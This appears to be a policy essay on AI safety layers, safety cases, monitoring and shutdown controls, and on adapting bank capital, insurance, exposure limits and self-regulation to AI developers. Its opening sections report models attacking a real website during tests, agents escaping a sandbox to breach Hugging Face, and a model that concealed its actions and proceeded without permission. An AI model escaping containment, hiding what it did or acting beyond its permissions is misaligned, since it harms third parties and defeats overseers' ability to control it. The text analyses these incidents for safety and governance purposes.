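Another group of incidents came from a mistake in setting up tests. Developers hire outside companies, such as Irregular, to measure how well their models can hack. In one of Irregular's tests, OpenAI told a model that it had no internet access, but the model did have access. The target's fictional name happened to match a real website, and the model attacked that site, treating it as part of the exercise.

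The mistake defeated two layers at once. Containment failed because the environment was open, and safety training helped little because the model had no reason to think the target was real. Monitoring could easily have failed for the same reason, since a reviewer who also believed the environment was closed would have seen a model doing its assigned task.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from the test environments of outside contractors. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Meta has also disclosed that a model accessed a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

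Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all came from the same underlying issue in one test scenario. Competing developers with their own models and staff had therefore all depended on one contractor's settings, much as banks can all depend on one cloud provider. Their separate tests gave less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of companies. SC Media is right to distinguish these cases from the Hugging Face breach, in which the models broke out of OpenAI's own environment. Better configuration checks would help most with the contractor's mistake, but would not be enough against a model that can find unknown flaws.

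#### A model that was less honest about its actions

OpenAI also found a shared weakness before release. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed worse than its predecessor in two respects. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The faults are worse together, because a user can't stop an unauthorised action that the model conceals. Testing caught them in this case, but the decline from one version to the next shows why a developer can't rely on measurements from an earlier model to judge how well safety training works in a new one.

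### Safety cases before training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

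OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea earlier, during training. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

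The proposed guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

- **Alignment:** developers should clean their training data, avoid rewarding models for cheating on tasks, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress.
- **Containment:** developers should use intermediate versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service that the model could reach during training.
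- **Monitoring:** a live system should detect misconduct, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. Developers should also store records where no one can alter them.

The guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or by customers. thezvi, a commentator on AI, doubted they would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

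#### What evidence of independence would look like

A developer could follow all three sets of guidelines and still have layers that fail together. If a safety case multiplies the layers' failure rates, or relies on one layer to cover for another, it should also include

- a list of the models, data, policy texts, servers, suppliers and people that each layer depends on;
- the results of running all the layers together on the same cases, with a count of joint failures;
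- tests of each layer on cases that have already defeated the others;
- new results whenever an update to a model could change how the layers fail.

OpenAI already does some of the third kind of test. According to its November document, teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests containment by assuming that alignment has failed, as a test of a backup should. But the attackers are the company's own models and may overlook the same flaws as the models that help defend the system. Their failure to escape is also weak evidence that the next, more capable model would fail. Human attackers and models from other developers would make the test more varied, although errors are highly correlated across companies' models, so changing the vendor may not be enough.

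To support a claim that safeguards fail together in at most one run in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a joint failure. Anthropic's review shows that developers do carry out evaluations on this scale. It found three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. This average is not a general failure rate for Anthropic's safeguards, because the cases arose in particular test environments, where the rate may have been far higher.

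Where such evidence is missing, an assessor could limit the credit given to the layers, as Britain's nuclear regulator does for several weak computer systems in one accident sequence. The assessor might count all layers that depend on the same base model as a single layer that fails at least 10% of the time. In the earlier example, the assumed joint failure rate would then be 10% for the three original layers and 1% after the developer replaced the monitor. Both figures are cautious, but they would give the developer a reason to add a different kind of layer rather than a fourth based on the same model.

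#### Whether the method suits advanced AI

Some researchers doubt that safety cases can work for highly capable AI. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) describes how a safety engineer draws a boundary between the system and its environment, then states the conditions in which the system will operate. Long argues that applying these steps to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work.

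The incidents of 2026 partly support this objection. Developers had treated test environments as closed, but models reached systems outside them. It is hard to define a boundary in advance when a model can find new ways past it. But a developer can list the services that two layers share, or check that an environment is offline, without a theory of intelligence. Such checks could have caught the contractor's mistake. They would be much weaker evidence that the safeguards would hold against a model that hides its intentions.

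It is also unclear who would check a safety case. In a later proposal, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each agreed capability threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on how well a model predicts text, and the criteria for passing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits, and outsiders can't verify the measurements OpenAI has published, according to InfoCom. An outside assessor would need the joint test results, including the failures, to judge a claim that the safeguards are independent.

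### Why partly dependent layers are still useful

Layers that share a base model can still stop much ordinary misuse. In the invented example, safety training alone would fail on 1,090 of every 10,000 harmful requests, including those that exploit the blind spot. Adding the classifier and the monitor cuts this to 102. Most people who make a harmful request probably won't search for a blind spot, so the reduction applies to them. An attacker who finds the blind spot and uses it every time gets past all three layers.

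Imperfect layers can also give people time to act. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. According to Business Today, that was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In that time, staff could have stopped the run even though containment had already failed.

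The replay used a known incident, which is easier to catch than a new one. An earlier exercise had the same limitation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and replayed a small set of cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI had used such failures to improve the safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

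An incident on 20 September is better evidence than a replay. A configuration fault gave a model in training limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. On that occasion, the fault that defeated containment did not also disable monitoring. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

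OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt the output of a research job's model within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if an individual job's shutdown function is faulty. But someone still has to give the order, usually in response to an alert from an AI monitor. A simple alarm on any network traffic leaving the sandbox would give staff a second warning that does not depend on a model's judgement.

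## Capital, insurance and exposure limits for AI developers

Faster alerts and shutdowns shorten an incident, but someone still has to bear the damage it causes. The capital, liquid assets and exposure limits that protect banks are harder to apply to AI developers, whose failures may kill people as well as cause financial losses.

### Why a firm that can't pay takes too little care

Steven Shavell gave the standard argument for making dangerous firms hold money in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it might do. Suppose it spends $x$ on precautions, after which an accident has probability $p(x)$ and does harm $h$. If the firm's wealth is $w$, its expected cost is

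$$x + p(x)\,\min(h, w)$$

The expected cost to society is $x + p(x)\,h$. If $w$ is smaller than $h$, the firm has no financial reason to care about the part of the harm it can't pay for.

Suppose an accident would do harm of 1,000, and a precaution costing 2 a year would cut its annual chance from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution saves society an average of 5 a year. A firm with wealth of 100 can lose no more than that, so it saves only 0.5 a year and would lose money by taking the precaution unless it had more than 400 to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect in environmental damage.

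The gap could be far larger for AI, because no company could pay for the damage from a major pandemic. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that someone might use an AI system to spread a virus worse than COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Stricter liability law alone would not close the gap. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, meaning that victims would not have to prove fault. The institute's outline of the bill includes no requirement to hold capital or buy insurance.

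In the example, strict liability makes the precaution worthwhile only if the firm has more than 400 at stake. Under a negligence rule, a careful firm owes nothing, so the precaution saves it 1% of its wealth and is worthwhile with only 200 at stake. But a negligence rule works only if a court can tell whether the firm was careful, and the institute argues that victims can't see what happens inside an AI company. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to judge how careful the firm was, but the firm's wealth matters more.

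### Capital held against harm

A capital requirement would put more of a developer's money at stake. It would also fit the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) suggestion to regulate the large companies that develop advanced AI instead of individual models.

One informal proposal sets reserves as a share of the revenue from a model: 1% to 3% for a narrow system with mostly verifiable output, 5% to 10% for an audited general model, and 20% to 35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify. But revenue is a poor measure of possible harm. A model still in testing earns nothing, so it would need no reserve, even though the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test.

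Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, starts with models used inside the company. The proposal replaces risk-weighted assets with a measure called effective compute-at-risk:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

$C$ is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. $A$ is its autonomy and $R$ its reach into other systems, both between 0 and 1. A developer with a high score would need larger "buffers" in the form of more testing, more independent audits, stricter limits on tools and slower deployment, rather than money. In the terms used for banks, most of these are barriers or exposure limits.

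The measure has two weaknesses. First, Mehta scales autonomy against the most autonomous system in the industry. A model with $C$ = 100, $A$ = 0.8 and $R$ = 0.5 scores 40. If a rival then builds a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's $A$ falls to 0.4 and its score to 20, although it is as dangerous as before. Second, the score depends on containment, because a model in a sandbox has almost no reach. Mehta therefore sets a minimum $R$ for highly capable models. That minimum would have to be substantial to account for the possibility of escape.

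Mehta also expects developers to game the scores, as banks do with risk weights, and proposes standard tables for setting $A$ and $R$ as a counterpart to the output floor.

#### What the capital would consist of

A capital ratio like those used for banks would do little to ensure that an AI developer could pay claims after an accident. A company that has raised billions from shareholders and spent the money on training has plenty of equity but perhaps little cash. Suppose it has no debts, 100 in government bonds and models worth 400, so its capital is 500. If an accident leads to claims of 300 and also makes customers stop using the models, the company may be able to pay only 100, because the accident has destroyed most of its capital.

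A useful rule would therefore require developers to hold safe assets separate from the business, more like a bank's liquid assets than its capital. If shareholders expect a return of 15% and government bonds pay 4%, holding a reserve of $10 billion costs $1.1 billion a year. The largest developers could afford this more easily than new competitors.

#### Harm that money can't repair

The more basic objection is that money compensates for harm without preventing it. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that some of the harms developers warn of are irreversible and largely impossible to compensate for, so regulators have to act before a release.

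Shavell argues that having money at stake changes what a firm does before an accident. But this incentive stops growing once a harm is large enough to take everything the firm has. A developer with 100 at stake has the same financial reason to prevent a harm of 1,000 as a harm of 1 million. Capital is therefore best suited to harms such as stolen data, failed payments and damaged software. It can supplement safeguards against mass death but can't replace them.

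### Insurance and correlated losses

Compulsory insurance is the main alternative to a reserve. A firm that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one voluntarily. If it is required to insure, a premium that reflects its precautions makes it pay for the risk every year. Shavell compared the two remedies in a 2005 article. Insurance works well if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. Otherwise, a fully insured firm has little reason to take care, and a minimum level of assets may work better.

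An insurer also needs its customers' losses to be mostly independent. Suppose it covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each company has a 1% chance of a total loss in a year. Claims average $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will almost never exceed $130 million, and a premium a little above $10,000 per company is enough.

Now suppose half of each company's risk comes from a defect in an AI model that all of them use. In most years claims are about $50 million, but once in 200 years they reach $10 billion. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs access to $10 billion to be sure of paying. If that access costs 5% a year, the premium rises to about $60,000.

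*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Dividing the customers in the example equally among three models would reduce the largest claim that one defect could cause by two-thirds, provided the models did not share the defect.

#### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Some insurers excluded AI from ordinary policies. W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability cover, and Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Others began selling cover written for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI product performs badly.

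According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was "silent": it came from policies that neither included nor excluded AI. Insurers had not priced this risk. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI and so has a commercial interest in new policies, but silent cover also caused years of disputes in insurance against cyberattacks.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. In the example, this would halve average claims and remove the year with $10 billion in claims. But it would leave the companies uninsured against the failure that hits all of them at once, when help elsewhere would be hardest to get.

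Catastrophe bonds could add some capacity. Investors put up the full amount in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens, so the money does not depend on an insurer's survival. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes such bonds for large AI disasters. But investors will not buy them until someone estimates the risk, and catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

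### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 is the usual model for insuring a catastrophe. It divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. The amounts below are approximate and reflect the limits set in 2023 and 2024.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cover | The operator's private insurer | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | All reactor operators, after an accident | up to $166 million per reactor, nearly $16 billion in total |
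| Harm above both | Congress decides | no fixed amount |

The operators' liability stops at the top of the pool, a little over $16 billion. The act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not guarantee an amount. Some comparisons with AI get these layers wrong. Thomas writes that the government insures the tier above $500 million, but that tier is the operators' pool. Trout and colleagues give an older figure of about $13 billion for the pool.

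The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. But the ceiling on liability brings back Shavell's problem for the worst accidents, because operators don't pay for damage above it. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that compensation for Fukushima would reach about $70 billion, more than four times the American limit.

The scheme would be harder to copy for AI because there are so few developers. Ten companies that each owed $166 million would raise less than $1.7 billion. To match the nuclear pool, each would have to owe about $1.6 billion.

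AI developers might also be unable to pay into a shared pool when the money was needed. Reactor operators pay into theirs only after an accident, in yearly instalments, which they can afford because they still sell electricity. If an AI disaster led customers and investors to abandon the whole industry, every developer in the pool would lose income at once, so collecting the money in advance would be safer.

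Trout and colleagues favour a mutual insurer, owned by the developers, whose members would inspect one another. The nuclear industry has a mutual insurer for damage to its own plants. The inspections may be more valuable than the cover, since members who pay for each other's accidents have a reason to look closely. Thomas is more sceptical and points out that insurance and direct regulation together did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The industry set up its own safety institute, INPO, after the accident.

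### Staged release, restricted access and limits on agents

A developer can set an exposure limit by releasing a model in stages. Suppose a flaw in an AI agent costs each user $200 an hour, and the developer needs two hours to notice it and withdraw the agent. The loss is $400 million if a million people have the agent, but $4 million if the developer has released it to only 1% of them. Staging limits the loss only if the flaw appears during the first stage, which may not happen if the flaw depends on a rare event or on many agents interacting.

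Restricted access limits who can misuse a capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic gave operators of critical infrastructure early access so that they could repair their systems first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model and shipped 423 security fixes that April, compared with 258 in all of 2025. The restriction gave defenders more time, which helps only if they repair flaws before attackers obtain a similar model.

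The third kind of limit applies to an agent's permissions, such as how much it may spend or which files it may change. If each agent may spend $500 a day, a million agents that run on the same model and share a flaw can lose $500 million in a day. The Basel rules would treat borrowers who depended on each other this closely as one counterparty. A developer should likewise set a combined limit for all agents that run on the same model.

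These limits are less certain than a bank's. A bank that lends 15 can't lose more than 15 on the loan, whatever the borrower does. A restriction that keeps an agent off the internet is a barrier that can fail, and the agent could then do harm there. A prepaid account containing $500 is closer to a true exposure limit, because the agent can't spend more than that unless it gets into another account.

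Limiting the number of organisations with access to a model doesn't help much when a single theft or misuse could do most of the possible harm. Even if only forty organisations had access, one stolen copy or one working design for a biological weapon could be enough. A developer also can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after publishing them.

#### A yardstick for the limit

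For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of a bank's Tier 1 capital would be its separate reserves plus its insurance, the money available to pay claims. If a developer had $2 billion and regulators applied the 25% limit on banks' large exposures, it could risk losing at most $500 million in one failure. If a flaw in an agent would cost $400 per user in the two hours the developer needed to notice it, the developer could release the agent to at most 1.25 million people at once. If it needed 20 hours and losses grew in proportion, the limit would be 125,000 people.

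No one seems to have published a proposal for such a limit. Mehta's effective compute-at-risk measures how much harm a model might do, but not how much of that harm anyone could absorb. Anthropic has proposed fines tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Revenue would be easy to measure, but a company may have spent it all, so it doesn't show how much loss the company could absorb.

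Deaths can't be measured against a reserve in this way. For a model that could help someone spread a disease, the relevant capacity would be the ability of laboratories and hospitals to detect and treat the disease, which no developer controls. A government would have to judge whether that capacity was enough before allowing the model's release.

### Testing all developers at the same time

A supervisor of AI developers could adapt bank stress tests by trying the same attack on every developer's safeguards in the same week. If each company tests alone, nobody learns whether one technique defeats every company's safeguards.

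Mehta proposes joint exercises, with scenarios such as a stolen model or a compromised training system, to measure how quickly developers and government respond. A central body would also collect reports and raise a warning if, for example, the same kind of jailbreak worked at two or more companies within a set period. That pattern would be the most direct evidence available of a weakness shared across the industry.

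Stress tests can also give false comfort. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guaranteed much of America's mortgage debt, passed their regulator's tests before 2008 and then needed about $190 billion in public money. The regulator had published the model behind the tests and not updated it for years. AI tests could become outdated within months.

An AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, whereas a loan's risk doesn't change when an examiner reviews it. No one can yet calculate how large a reserve a failed test should require, so supervisors would have to respond to a failure by ordering repairs or delaying a release.

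Mehta also acknowledges that a central bank can lend to a bank whose buffers have run out, whereas no institution could undo the damage if a misaligned AI system spread. AI safety therefore has to depend more than banking does on tests and limits applied beforehand.

### A self-regulatory body like FINRA

American stockbrokers must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its more than 3,000 member firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one on 14 July, according to Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump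 administration was considering its own version.

The case for such a body rests on competition, expertise and speed. A developer that delays a model for safety may lose customers unless its rivals have to follow the same rule. Industry fees could pay for engineers who cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress is likely to allow for civil servants. Minor changes to tests could take effect at once, and the supervisor could reverse them.

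*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a regulatory body with more independent members than industry members on its board. If the body fails to act, a government supervisor can write a rule itself. Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because each wants its rivals examined.

Experience in finance gives reason to doubt that. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and earned the dealers more from each trade. The dealers' own association was supposed to police them. Rivals watch each other when one of them gains from breaking a rule, but not when all of them gain. AI developers may likewise share an interest in easy tests.

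FINRA also failed to uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud, although it oversaw his brokerage firm. Thomas argues that fraud would be harder to hide among a dozen AI companies than among thousands of brokers. That is plausible, but each AI company would have more influence over the body overseeing it.

Congress widened the SEC's powers over self-regulatory bodies in 1975. The Cato Institute warns that a body able to expel a developer could decide whether that developer may sell its models at all. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts self-regulation only as one part of a system. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, would rather create a public agency.

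Either kind of regulator could become a shared cause of failure. If every developer has to pass the same tests, they will all tend to miss whatever the tests leave out. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring each developer to add tests from a different outside group.

### What the law requires now

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly require developers to provide information and manage risk. They do not require developers to hold capital or insurance against catastrophic harm. They also do not set a numerical exposure limit, require concurrent stress tests or create a self-regulatory body.

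| Place | Main rules for developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|
| European Union | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| United States, federal | No comparable statute; a voluntary accord on controls and audits |
| California, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |

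Illinois has regulated employers' use of AI since January 2026, but that law does not cover developers' finances either.

The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which could serve as an exposure limit in an emergency. New EU rules make producers of defective software sold from 9 December 2026 liable without proof of fault, but do not require them to be able to pay compensation.

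The US federal government has improvised its AI policy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. The accord of 29 September commits its signatories to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside auditors and a board committee. It has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026) and was still voluntary in early December (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

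Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed going much further by creating federal charters for AI companies, modelled on those of national banks. Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, and inspectors could order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the plan as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill.

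New York has come closest to bank supervision in its choice of regulator. It is placing its new AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Others in the department know how to set capital requirements, but the AI law does not give the office the power to impose them.
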